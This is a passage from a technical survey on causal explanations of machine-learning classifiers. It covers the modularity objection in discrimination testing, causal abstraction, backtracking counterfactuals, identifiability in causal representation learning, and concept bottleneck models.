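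Toker and colleagues reply that a faithful explanation has to describe the model correctly, not the world, and they know which two texts they gave the model and what it did with each. I find this mostly convincing for grading explanation methods. The best matching method also had the lowest error on all three graphs, so its lead doesn't depend on one set of equations. But every matching method chose from texts that the same equations had generated, while the rewriting model had to guess how strongly the attributes were linked, so its low score partly reflects how well it guessed the stipulated strengths.

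The reply works less well for statements about a particular model, because a total effect depends on both the model and the graph. If smiling raised the chance of high cheekbones to 0.9 instead of 0.6, the total effect in the worked example would be 0.58 instead of 0.49, with no change to the classifier. The graph also affects counterfactual images. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) deliberately used a wrong graph for CelebA faces and got a very different counterfactual. Bjøru and colleagues therefore stress that people must interpret an explanation in the context that generated it and, when the equations are uncertain, calculate a range of answers across all the equations that fit the data.

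A simpler precaution is to repeat the calculation with the doubtful arrow removed. Without the arrow from smiling to cheekbones, the total effect of smiling falls from 0.49 to 0.40. If both figures would lead to the same decision about the classifier, the researcher doesn't need to settle whether the arrow is correct.

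## What if one attribute is made up of others?

When we are unsure whether one attribute causes another, it helps to repeat the calculation with that arrow removed from the causal graph. This doesn't help when one attribute is part of another, because the graph is then wrong with or without the arrow. For example, praise for the food is part of a restaurant review's overall favourability, not a cause of it.

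### Crimson and red

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, use an old philosophical example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson card, we can say it pecked because the card was crimson or because the card was red. But being crimson did not cause the card to be red, because being crimson is a way of being red.

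Philosophers call the relationship between a thing and what makes it up constitution. (Strictly, a shade is a specific version of a colour and not a part of it, but it causes testers the same trouble.) Constitution differs from causation in its timing. A stone breaks a window a moment after someone throws it, whereas August does not come first and then bring about summer, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) point out in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*

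The difference matters because interventions require modularity, meaning that we can change one variable without altering the mechanisms behind the others. The card's colour and the bird's pecking meet this requirement. Painting the card blue stops the pecking, and giving the bird a treat changes the pecking but not the card. The card's colour and its shade don't meet it, because a model with both as variables would let us set the colour to blue and leave the shade at crimson, and no such card can exist. Blond and black hair caused the same problem in Goyal and colleagues' definition.

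### The argument that sex is not modular

With colours, the remedy is to leave out one of the two variables. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that causal diagrams of discrimination make the same mistake with social categories, where the remedy is less obvious. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women applied more often to the departments that were hardest to enter, and within departments the gap vanished. Pearl's diagram of the case has an arrow from sex to admission and an indirect path through choice of department. He takes the direct effect to represent intentional discrimination.

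Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument against such diagrams goes roughly as follows.

1. A diagram with separate arrows from sex to choice of department and from sex to admission assumes modularity. One could change either mechanism and leave the other as it was.
2. The diagram therefore assumes that sex would mean the same thing, and affect admissions officers in the same way, in a world where men and women applied to mathematics equally often.
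3. But patterns like this one are part of what sex is as a social category. Being a woman in our society includes being treated as less suited to mathematics.
4. Changing the pattern would therefore change the category, and its other effects might change too.
5. So sex is not modular, and the "direct effect of sex" does not isolate sex from the patterns around it.

Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend it by imagining an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be irrational and unkind, but it would not be the kind of discrimination that worries us when people are rejected for their sex. They conclude that sex must consist of more than a bodily trait. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, having them would also come to mean more.

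The earlobe example is good evidence that social patterns make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. It is weaker evidence that those patterns are part of what sex is, because they could also make discrimination worse if they were only lasting effects of sex.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one could tell an employer about Clara, a Catholic who hasn't been to Mass since she was six, and see what happens. But they deny that comparing Clara with a churchgoer isolates the effect of Mass from that of Catholicism, because Mass remains part of what "Catholic" means. Kohler-Hausmann had already argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2018) that the problem with the causal model of discrimination is not the practical limits on manipulating race.

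### What did the résumé study change?

The standard test case is a field experiment that Bertrand and Mullainathan describe in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés that were randomly assigned white-sounding or African-American-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while applicants with African-American-sounding names had to send about 15.

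The experimenters changed names, but their conclusion is about race. A causal diagram that justifies this inference seems to need both name and race as variables. But if names like Jamal are part of the social meaning of being Black, a diagram with both variables is not modular.

One reply, from James Greiner and Donald Rubin, is that the study varies the employer's perception of race, not race itself. This describes the experiment well, but a diagram can't simply replace race with this perception. Weinberger (2023) notes in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that earlier discrimination may have affected the applicant's qualifications, and this employer's perception did not cause that effect.

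Perceptions may also be as hard to separate as the attributes. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names, but *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites other studies in which Black-sounding names triggered beliefs about class and criminal record. Suppose a researcher compares prosecutors' decisions about Black and white suspects with the same criminal record. If perceiving a suspect as Black includes expecting a record, then holding the record fixed removes part of the effect of perceived race. The researcher may have a good reason to hold it fixed, such as a belief that equal records deserve equal treatment, but should state that this is a view about fairness.

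Weinberger's own reply is that the name signals race. An experimenter who wants to test whether a painting's authenticity affects its price cannot turn a forgery into an original, but can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. We learn about authenticity from the label because labels outside the experiment are usually accurate. Similarly, the experimenter gives the applicant a name they would plausibly have if their race were different. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names using birth certificates and a survey. They dropped some, such as Maurice and Jerome, that were disproportionately African-American but that respondents did not recognise as such.

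This works when the tester can list the signals. It would fail if an employer could still infer race from the applicant's college or neighbourhood. Weinberger also describes a restaging of a 2016 presidential debate in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, using the original words and gestures. Many spectators disliked the male Clinton more than the original. That doesn't show that Clinton's gender had done her no harm, because people interpret a smile differently on a man and on a woman. A better test would change the smiling too, but it is hard to say which other behaviours should also change.

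A language model that screens résumés is an easier case than a live debate because the text contains every signal the model receives. But Mossé and colleagues object that this reply has to treat the applicant's university, social position and everything else as signals of race rather than parts of it. Race then consists of little more than appearance and ancestry, a view Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject.

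Maya Sen and Omar Wasow accept that race has many parts, calling it a "bundle of sticks" of which an experiment changes one or two. Weinberger replies that this doesn't explain why the experimenters chose those particular names. Kohler-Hausmann worries that changing one stick may rearrange the bundle. For example, a study that sent a city's recruiters huge numbers of résumés from applicants named Jamal could change how they understand the name. Mossé and colleagues answer that it's reasonable to assume this won't happen in a small study, but not under a sweeping policy. The assumption is also reasonable when testing a finished model, because the test doesn't change the model. But training a model on thousands of edited résumés could change what it associates with each name.

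### Using two models instead of one

Mossé and colleagues formalize the bundle idea. They drop the assumption that an attribute and its constituents belong in the same causal model. Applied to the bird, their method has four steps.

1. Write a detailed model, in which the card's shade determines whether the bird pecks.
2. Write a simpler model, in which the card's colour determines whether the bird pecks.
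3. State the alignment, a function that assigns each detailed value to a simpler one. Crimson and scarlet map to red, and cyan and turquoise map to blue.
4. Check causal consistency. Change crimson to cyan in the detailed model and translate the result into the terms of the simpler one. Then translate the change first, to red and blue, and make it in the simpler model. The two routes must agree, here that the bird stops pecking, and they must agree for every such change.

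If the check succeeds, colour is an abstraction of shade, and it makes sense to say that redness causes pecking. Each model is modular because it doesn't contain both shade and colour. If the trainer had rewarded the bird only for pecking at scarlet, the check would fail, because changing scarlet to cyan would stop the pecking but changing crimson to cyan would make no difference.

For the résumé study, the detailed model contains the applicant's name, appearance, ancestry, education and so on, and the simpler model contains race. Mossé and colleagues match each résumé to the race that is most common among the people it could describe. The study then relies on the equation

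P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂))

where the two résumés differ only in the name and P is a probability. The right-hand side is what the experimenters measure. Causal consistency is what would entitle them to the left-hand side.

The alignment also determines whether an edit changes race at all. Suppose a résumé lists Howard, a historically Black university, so most people with that résumé are Black whatever their first name. Changing Greg to Jamal on that résumé then does not change its assigned race.

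### One change with several effects

Under Mossé and colleagues' alignment, changing either Greg to Jamal or Harvard to Howard may change the race that best fits a résumé. If the two edits affect callbacks differently, there is no single answer to how much a change of race affects them.

Suppose we call a restaurant review in CEBaB favourable if it praises at least three of the four aspects. One review praises the service and ambiance but criticises the food and noise, so turning either complaint into praise makes it favourable. Abraham and colleagues found that changing criticism of the food to praise raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, and the same change for noise raised it by 0.75. If those averages hold for this review, making it favourable raises the predicted rating by 1.90 or 0.75 stars, depending on which complaint we change. The average effect is about 1.3 stars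 if we make the two edits equally often, and about 1.7 if we make four food edits for every noise edit.

Mossé and colleagues allow approximate consistency, which requires the average effect to be very close to almost all the individual effects. An average of 1.3 is not close to 0.75 or 1.90, so this definition of "favourable" fails even the weaker requirement. A tester could narrow the definition or report the mix of edits with the result.

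Even a consistent alignment doesn't determine which comparison to make. In *Bostock*, a US Supreme Court case about an employee fired for being gay, the majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have been fired. Mossé and colleagues say that choosing between such comparisons is partly a moral question. A tester who considers clothing part of gender may still dress both actors in skirts, to compare how employers treat women with how they treat men who don't conform to gender norms.

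They use their framework to answer the charge that the effect of race is incoherent, but this doesn't settle whether race has one stable effect. They leave open whether any plausible alignment would stay even approximately consistent across contexts.

### Supposing a different past

Backtracking counterfactuals, which change the background circumstances and keep every equation, avoid intervening altogether. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, give the idea a general formal definition, with an example that uses three equations:

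X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y, Z = X + Y + U_Z

We could read X as the quality of a restaurant's kitchen, Y as the quality of one meal there and Z as the diner's enthusiasm. The U terms are noise, and U_Y is the kitchen's luck that evening. Suppose that X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so their noise terms are 1, 1 and −1. What would be different if Y had been 3?

| Explanation of the better meal | Kitchen (X) | Luck (U_Y) | Enthusiasm (Z) |
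|---|---|---|---|
| Someone intervenes on the meal | 1 | No longer matters | 3 |
| Better luck | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A better kitchen | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Half of each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The last three rows are all backtracking answers, and infinitely many others fit the equations. To choose among them, the tester needs a measure of how close each alternative past is to the real one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues center a bell curve on each noise term's actual value. If r is the variance allowed for the kitchen divided by the variance allowed for luck, the expected enthusiasm is 3 + r/(1 + r). Equal variances give 3.5. If the kitchen is much less likely than luck to have been different, the answer approaches 3.

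An interventional counterfactual describes what a change would bring about, while a backtracking one describes what would have to have been different for the change to occur. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to backtrack when asked about a counterfactual's causes, while most did not backtrack when asked about its effects.

Backtracking breaks no laws, so it never produces a blue card that is crimson. That makes it suitable for constituted attributes in one respect, but it can't reveal causal structure. If two attributes always agree, backtracking gives the same answers whether the first causes the second, the second causes the first or they share a cause.

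Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, use backtracking to study discrimination without changing anyone's race or sex. They imagine an employer who hires anyone who belongs to the majority group or is qualified, then keep an applicant's group fixed and ask what could explain a job offer. A minority applicant with an offer must be qualified, while a majority applicant would get one whether qualified or not. This exposes the unfair rule without requiring modularity.

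But the method doesn't isolate the model's behaviour. In one simulation, older and younger applicants had unequal access to a qualification, and every model failed the researchers' test of equal opportunity. They point out that even a model that predicted at random would fail, because its predictions can't remove an existing imbalance among the applicants. Someone auditing a hiring model would need another test to find out how much the model itself contributes to the imbalance.

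### What to declare before making pairs

Each position can apply to attributes other than social categories, such as whether a review is favourable. The table compares the two cases and lists what a tester should decide before testing.

| Position | Race on a résumé | A favourable review | What to declare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity objection | Race has no effect separate from the social patterns that make it up | Favourability and praise for the food don't belong in one causal model | What makes up the attribute and, for discrimination, what counts as fair treatment |
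| Vary the perception | Change what the employer believes | Change the model's learned concept of favourability | Which other beliefs are part of the perception |
| Vary a signal | Change the name | Change a star rating printed above the text | Which signals track the attribute, the evidence for this, and what else could reveal it |
| Vary one constituent | Change the name or the university | Change the comments on the food | The full list of constituents and which ones change |
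| Use two models | Match each résumé to a race | Count the aspects praised | The alignment, the mix of edits, the comparison to make and how much their effects may differ |
| Backtrack | Ask what would explain a callback | Ask what would have made the review favourable | Which earlier conditions may differ and how to measure closeness |

The hardest part of the modularity objection applies only to the résumé. In the review, praise for the food still can't vary independently of everything that makes the review favourable. But the meaning of "favourable" doesn't depend on an admissions office or labour market, so editing the food comments doesn't risk changing the category.

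The signal approach works less well for the review than for the résumé. A name can stand in for information about race that the rest of the résumé leaves out, but the comments below a printed star rating already show whether the review is favourable. If the model still predicts a low rating after someone changes two stars to five, it may have relied on the comments.

With backtracking, the tester also has to decide how far back the differences may go. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that fixing enough of the earlier variables turns a backtracking counterfactual into an ordinary one. In the restaurant example, if the kitchen's quality is fixed, only luck can explain the better meal, and the diner's enthusiasm is 3, as it is under an intervention.

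A tester who can't defend any alignment can still describe each edit literally and report its effect. "Turning complaints about the food into praise raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars" is a clear result that doesn't depend on anyone's definition of a favourable review.

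## Can learned concepts separate attributes that depend on each other?

Causal representation learning tries to build models that learn from data one internal variable for each attribute and how those variables affect one another. With such a model, testers could raise the smile variable, let the learned equations adjust the cheekbones, and draw the new face. They would then have fewer edits to argue about.

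In the standard set-up, every observation comes from the equation

x = g(z)

Here x is the data the learner receives, such as the pixels of a photograph. The hidden causes z might be smiling, cheekbone height and lighting, and g is the process that turns them into pixels. The causes may also affect one another, and a causal graph describes these effects. The learner has to infer the causes, the process and the graph from x alone.

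No data could settle everything. Listing the causes in another order, or measuring the smile from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, leaves every picture as it was. The best possible result is therefore recovery up to order and rescaling, in which each learned variable tracks exactly one true cause. Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, write this as

ẑ_π(i) = φᵢ(zᵢ)

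where ẑ is the learned list, π reorders it, and φᵢ smoothly stretches the scale of one variable without losing information. For a tester this is as good as full recovery, because a few labelled photographs will show which variable tracks smiling and on what scale.

Many theorems guarantee only partial recovery of the variables. In block recovery, two learned numbers might together determine the smile and the cheekbones without either number tracking the smile alone. In other results, a learned variable may mix the true variable with its parents (direct causes) or its ancestors (direct and indirect causes). The recovered graph may also show only which variables are upstream of which, not which effects are direct.

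### Rotating two independent causes

Even independent causes are hard to recover. Suppose that smiling, z₁, and lighting, z₂, are independent and that each follows a standard bell curve. Now define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

This rotates the two axes by 45 degrees (and flips one of them). The new variables are also independent, and each follows a standard bell curve. Since u and v determine z₁ and z₂, a suitable g can produce every photograph from them, with the same frequencies as before. A learner that sees only photographs therefore cannot distinguish the two pairs. But if it learns u and v, they each change by about 0.71 when either the smile or the lighting changes by one unit.

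Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem is general. For any set of two or more independent causes with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to mix them completely and still produce the same observations. This is true even if the causes aren't normally distributed. Recovering the causes therefore requires further assumptions about the model and the data, or further information.

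They also trained more than 14,000 models, using six methods on eight datasets, to test whether the methods' built-in biases were enough to separate the factors in practice. The random seed and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify those models without labels.

### Training on correlated data

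Another difficulty is that real attributes are seldom independent. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) trained 4,260 models on pictures of simple scenes in which they controlled every factor. In each dataset, they made two factors, such as object size and viewing angle, rise together and let the others vary independently. A parameter σ sets how far the pair can deviate from a linear relationship, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation.

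The models were variational autoencoders whose code for each picture had ten numbers. Träuble and colleagues gave each pair of factors an entanglement score, which is higher when the two factors share the same numbers. These are the averages for the models that had no labels or other help:

| Dataset | Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
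| Shapes3D | Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites | Orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D | Two movements of a robot arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large in Shapes3D and small in the other two datasets. In one Shapes3D model, changing one number moved the picture along the trend, with size and angle growing together, while changing another moved it away from the trend.

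Better training would not have helped, because these models assume that their ten numbers are independent. If one number encoded size and another encoded angle, the model would also generate large objects at small angles, which the training data does not contain. It would therefore fit the data worse than a model that mixed the two. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a model that fits correlated data perfectly must be entangled.

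Träuble and colleagues calculated several standard measures of disentanglement and found no clear trend with the strength of the correlation. They attribute this partly to averaging, which can hide a single entangled pair. Shapes3D has six factors, which make 15 pairs. If one pair scores 0.38 and the other 14 score 0.09, the average is only 0.11. Even when the researchers restricted the standard measures to the two correlated factors, only one measure clearly tracked the entanglement. A tester should therefore check the score for the pair in question.

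Two remedies worked. The first was to fit a small correction to the trained model using labels for the two correlated factors. With 100 labelled pictures, this lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17 for the strongest correlation in Shapes3D. The second was to train on pairs of pictures that differ in a single factor, without indicating which one. These models often separated the factors perfectly, even when the pairs followed the same correlation.

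The second remedy is circular for our purposes because its training pairs are already counterfactual pairs, or close to it. It helps most when such pairs arise naturally, as in neighbouring frames of a video of a moving robot arm.

### One perfect intervention for each hidden variable

Other researchers drop the assumption of independence and use data from several environments, across which the hidden causes change but g does not. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of change. A soft intervention alters how a variable depends on its direct causes. A perfect intervention removes that dependence but still lets the variable vary at random. A do-intervention sets the variable to a fixed value.

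They study the case where g and all the causal links are linear, and give an example with two hidden variables. Z₂ is pure noise, ε₂, and it affects the other variable through Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁. The learner observes

X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

Substituting for the hidden variables gives X₁ = −2ε₁ + 4ε₂ and X₂ = 2ε₁ − 3ε₂. A different model could therefore treat ε₁ and ε₂ as the hidden variables, with neither affecting the other. The two models fit the observations equally well.

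Intervening on Z₂ doesn't distinguish the two models. Cutting the variance of Z₂ from 1 to 1/4 lowers the variance of X₁ from 20 to 8, and so does making the same cut to ε₂ in the rival model. A perfect intervention on Z₁ can tell them apart. If Z₁ becomes independent noise with variance 1, then X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ has variance 4 + 4 = 8. The rival model can't reproduce this through a change to its first variable, because its second variable alone contributes 16 to the variance of X₁.

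Squires and colleagues prove that observational data plus one perfect intervention on each hidden variable are enough to recover the variables and the whole graph, and that in the worst case fewer interventions are not enough. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the result to cases with more hidden variables than observed ones, provided the noise is not Gaussian.

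These theorems assume unlimited data. In simulations with five hidden variables, Squires and colleagues used between 2,500 and 250,000 samples, and the errors shrank as the sample grew. In a simulation based on measurements of 90,000 lung-cancer cells, the links were weaker, and they used between one million and 100 million samples.

### Soft interventions leave variables mixed

Perfect interventions are hard to carry out, so it matters what soft ones can do. Suppose cheekbone height c depends on smile strength s through c = 0.3s + noise. A numbing injection is a soft intervention because it weakens this dependence without removing it, changing the equation to c = 0.2s + noise.

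The mixture m = c − 0.2s equals 0.1s + noise before the injection. Afterwards, it is only noise, as it would be after a perfect intervention on m. A linear g can produce the same faces from s and m as from s and c. The learner therefore can't distinguish a soft intervention on the cheekbones from a perfect intervention on the mixture, and may well learn the mixture.

This affects only some single-attribute tests. For example, a tester could run the earlier face classifier, which has weights of 0.4 for smiling and 0.3 for cheekbones, on faces edited by changing the learned variables.

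| Test | Correct answer | Answer using s and m | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of one unit of smile | 0.40 | 0.46 | Holding m fixed raises the cheekbones by 0.2 |
| Total effect of one unit of smile | 0.49 | 0.49 | m rises by 0.1, so the cheekbones rise by the correct 0.3 |
| Effect of one unit of cheekbones | 0.30 | 0.30 | With s fixed, changing m changes only the cheekbones |
| Response of the cheekbone variable when only the smile changes | 0 | −0.2 | m contains some of the smile |

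The total effect is still correct because the learned equation for m compensates for the mixing, but the direct effect is wrong because the tester holds m fixed instead of the cheekbones. The last row matters most for testing learned concepts, because m fits all the data but still changes when the smile changes and the cheekbones do not.

### Nonlinear models and more general environments

Photographs need a nonlinear g, for which the guarantees either require more data or are weaker. Acartürk and colleagues report that von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) and Varıcı and colleagues (2025) recover each variable separately for a general g. But their results require two matched perfect interventions on every hidden variable. Each must affect that variable alone, and the two must have sufficiently different effects. Squires and colleagues mention that Brehmer and colleagues (2022) instead learn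 the hidden graph from pairs of observations made before and after an unknown intervention. Both observations must be of the same case, which is rarely possible in biology because measuring a cell often destroys it.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) requires much less control. Environments may change several variables at once, the changes may be soft, and the changed variables need not be known. If the links are nonlinear and the noise follows a bell curve, the method recovers the whole graph, but each variable may stay mixed with its "surrounding parents". A surrounding parent is a direct cause of the variable that also directly causes everything the variable directly causes.

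In a graph with only smiling and cheekbones, smiling is a surrounding parent of the cheekbones, because the cheekbones have no effects. The learned smiling concept is then free of cheekbones, but the learned cheekbone concept may include some smiling. Suppose the graph also includes glasses, which smiling pushes up only by raising the cheeks. Smiling is then no longer a surrounding parent, and the method can separate the cheekbones from smiling. Intuitively, replacing the cheekbones with a mixture of cheekbones and smiling would now require an extra arrow from smiling to the glasses, and the method looks for the graph with the fewest arrows.

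This requires many environments. Ng and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of eight for smiling and cheekbones alone, and 14 for a chain of three variables. Their experiments are simulations with three hidden variables.

Acartürk and colleagues instead pursue a weaker goal, recovering all the affected variables as one block. Their interventions may be soft and may affect unknown groups of variables. The block must contain every direct cause of its members, and the interventions must vary it in as many independent directions as it has variables. Smiling and cheekbones together could form such a block, but cheekbones alone could not, because the block would leave out smiling, which affects them. In a simulated robot task that violated some of the theorem's assumptions, the learned block still kept much of the information about the robot's pose.

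| Data | Main restriction | What the data fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | Independent causes, any g | Not the individual causes | Locatello and colleagues |
| One soft intervention per variable | Linear g and links | Each variable mixed with its ancestors, and which variables are upstream | Squires and colleagues |
| One perfect intervention per variable | Linear g and links | Each variable and the whole graph | Squires and colleagues |
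| Many environments with unknown changes | Nonlinear links, bell-curve noise | Each variable mixed with its surrounding parents, and the whole graph | Ng and colleagues |
| Interventions on unknown groups | The group includes its members' causes | The group as a block | Acartürk and colleagues |

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, put many of these results into one framework and ask what happens when the environments are not varied enough. In their main example, the data determine only the part of the representation that the environments varied, up to a linear map and a shift. If the environments changed only smiling and lighting, the data might not determine how the model should represent glasses.

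Yi and colleagues also show that two models can match on every environment in the data and still differ on a new one. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how the new environment relates to the old ones. Suppose three treatments can each be on or off, and all three together have no joint effect beyond those of the pairs. Data from the seven conditions with at most two treatments on then determine the eighth. With ten treatments and the same assumption, the 56 conditions with at most two treatments on determine all 1,024. This could greatly reduce the data needed for rare combinations, but data from the observed conditions can't confirm that the assumption holds in the missing ones.

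### Concept bottleneck models

Labels alone don't solve the problem. A concept bottleneck model uses them in two stages. The first network scores each named attribute in a picture, such as "black bill", and the second predicts the class, such as the bird's species, from those scores alone. The names make the model look easy to interpret, but they don't ensure that each score depends on the attribute it is named after.

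In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher erased the bill from a photograph of a bird, and a trained model still predicted attributes of the bill with high confidence. Its confidence stayed high for two of the three bill attributes shown, even after they removed the whole head.

To study the cause, they generated pictures containing two to four objects, chosen from six shapes. In each training set, one pair of shapes always appeared together or not at all. They then tested the models on pictures without this correlation.

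| Shapes that always appeared together | Accuracy on the first | Accuracy on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere (a faceted ball) | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cone and cube | 99.8% | 45.1% |
| Sphere and cube | 78.4% | 66.1% |
| Sphere and cylinder | 71.7% | 70.9% |

In the first two rows, the model learned to detect one shape and reported the other whenever that shape was present. If the test pictures contain two, three or four different shapes equally often, a detector that reported an icosphere whenever a torus was present would be right about 44% of the time, which is close to the measured 43.1%. In the last two rows, the model learned neither shape properly. Accuracy also fell on similar shapes outside the pair, for example to 80.7% on cylinders when cubes always came with cones.

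A correlation of 1 is an extreme case. With the full training set, accuracy on icospheres dropped only once their correlation with tori reached about 0.9, though with less data it dropped at lower correlations. Heidemann and colleagues also gave more weight to training pictures that contained only one of the two shapes. This raised accuracy on icospheres from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94, but it can't be done at a correlation of 1, where there are no such pictures.

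Removing the shape from the picture revealed the problem, as did comparing accuracy on pictures with both or neither of the two shapes to accuracy on pictures with only one. An ordinary test set with the same correlation as the training data did not reveal it.

The direction of causation also matters. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, built a dataset in which attribute A causes attribute B, and B is easier to read from the input. Of 40,000 training examples, 400 came from an intervention that set B independently of A. The trained network identified B with 100% accuracy both on ordinary data and when B was set independently. Its accuracy on A fell from 99.97% on ordinary data to 58.56% when B was set independently, because it had learned to identify A largely from B.

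They also prove that linear models do this even with unlimited data. If the input gives a noisy reading of A, the part that shows B provides a second reading of A, and the model with the lowest training error uses both. This helps the model predict A, but it means the detector no longer measures A alone.

The proposed method penalises dependence between the two learned concepts only on the interventional examples, where A and B are independent. When half of the training data was interventional, accuracy on A under intervention was about 88%, compared with 77% for ordinary training. When only 1% was interventional, the best version of the method reached 78%, compared with 60% for ordinary training. The method requires knowing which variable the intervention changed and what that variable's direct causes are.

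### Adding a causal graph to the bottleneck

Concept bottleneck models let a user overwrite a concept's score and see how the prediction changes. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, the other scores stay the same, so overwriting the score for smiling, for example, shows the direct effect of that score on the prediction.

Some newer models put a causal graph over the concepts, so that each concept's value depends on its parents' values. Overwriting the smile then also updates the cheekbones, so the intervention measures the smile's total effect. The same intervention can therefore measure two different effects, depending on the model.

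The graph also requires specifying why the user is overwriting the score. Suppose that half of all faces smile, that 60% of smiling faces and 30% of the others have high cheekbones, and that the picture doesn't show whether the person is smiling. A user who asks what would happen if the cheekbones were high is intervening, so the probability of a smile should stay at one half. If the user is instead correcting a mistake because the cheekbones in the picture plainly are high, the correction is evidence, and the probability of a smile should rise to two thirds. A model that treats every correction as an intervention would ignore that evidence.

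A causal graph doesn't correct bad detectors either. If the cheekbone score actually measures smiling, the arrow from smiling to cheekbones links smiling to a second measure of itself, and the "total effect" counts the smile twice.

### Which assumptions can a tester check?

Some of the assumptions behind the theorems leave traces in the data, and others don't.

| Assumption | Can the tester check it? | How, or why not |
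|---|---|---|
| Every combination of values can occur | Yes, for labelled attributes | Count the combinations |
| The samples are independent | Mostly | Look at how the data was collected; neighbouring video frames are not independent |
| The number of hidden variables is known | In the linear case | Count the independent directions in which the observations vary |
| Each intervention changes one variable | Partly, in the linear case | Some violations leave a visible trace |
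| The interventions are perfect | Not from the linear data described above | A soft intervention looks like a perfect one on a mixture |
| g is the same in every environment | Not from the pictures alone | A new camera could look like a change in the hidden causes |
| The picture determines all the hidden causes | Not from the pictures alone | A scarf may hide the mouth, and unlabelled causes may leave no trace |

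The first and easiest check is whether every combination of the attributes occurs in the data, and real data often fails it. Heidemann and colleagues wanted to compare accuracy on traffic signs that had both or neither of two attributes with accuracy on signs that had only one. They had enough pictures to do so for only 18 of 903 pairs. An octagonal shape and the word "stop", for example, both belong only to the stop sign, so no sign has just one of them. If one attribute is a part or version of another, some combinations are impossible by definition. No card can be crimson but not red, for example. The theorems of Ng and of Acartürk assume that all combinations of the hidden variables are possible, so they can't be used to separate such attributes.

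The check for single-variable interventions uses the precision matrix, the inverse of the observations' covariance matrix. Squires and colleagues show that if an intervention changes one variable in a linear model, the difference between the precision matrices before and after has rank one or two. A higher rank therefore rules out a single-variable intervention, but a rank of two doesn't confirm one, because changing two variables that have no causes of their own also gives rank two. The matrix also doesn't identify which real action changes a single variable.

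CelebA records no interventions, so none of the interventional theorems applies to it. Researchers can still use its labels to find which combinations of attributes are missing and to measure how accurate a detector is on smiling faces without high cheekbones.

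## When can data settle what an intervention would do?

CelebA's labels show which faces are smiling and which have high cheekbones, but not what would happen to a particular face if the person stopped smiling. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) studies when such data are still enough to work out how a classifier would respond to such a change.

Their answer depends on what the classifier takes as input, which may be pixels or a list of named attributes. A model, in their sense, includes both the classifier and the process that produces the faces. They call a class of models causally interpretable for a given question if all the models in it that imply the same observed data (attributes, images and outputs) also give the same answer to the question. A typical question is the value of

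P(Ŷ_{S=0} = 1 | X = x)

which is the probability that the classifier would call the person in photograph x attractive if that person had not been smiling. When models that fit the data equally well give different answers, more data of the same kind won't help.

### Classifiers that read pixels

Hwang and colleagues prove that classifiers working from pixels are never causally interpretable, whatever the causal graph and whichever attribute changes. To make their abstract example concrete, suppose a lamp in a photographer's studio signals when to smile, everyone follows the signal, and the lamp leaves a glint in their eyes. One classifier outputs "attractive" for faces with a smile, and another for faces with a glint. Smiles and glints always occur together, so the two classifiers agree on every photograph.

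The smile classifier and the glint classifier would disagree about a man who kept a straight face while the lamp was on, because only the smile classifier's output would change. In the paper's version, 60% of people smile. If nobody smiled, the classifier that relies on smiling would call nobody attractive, while the other would still call 60% attractive.

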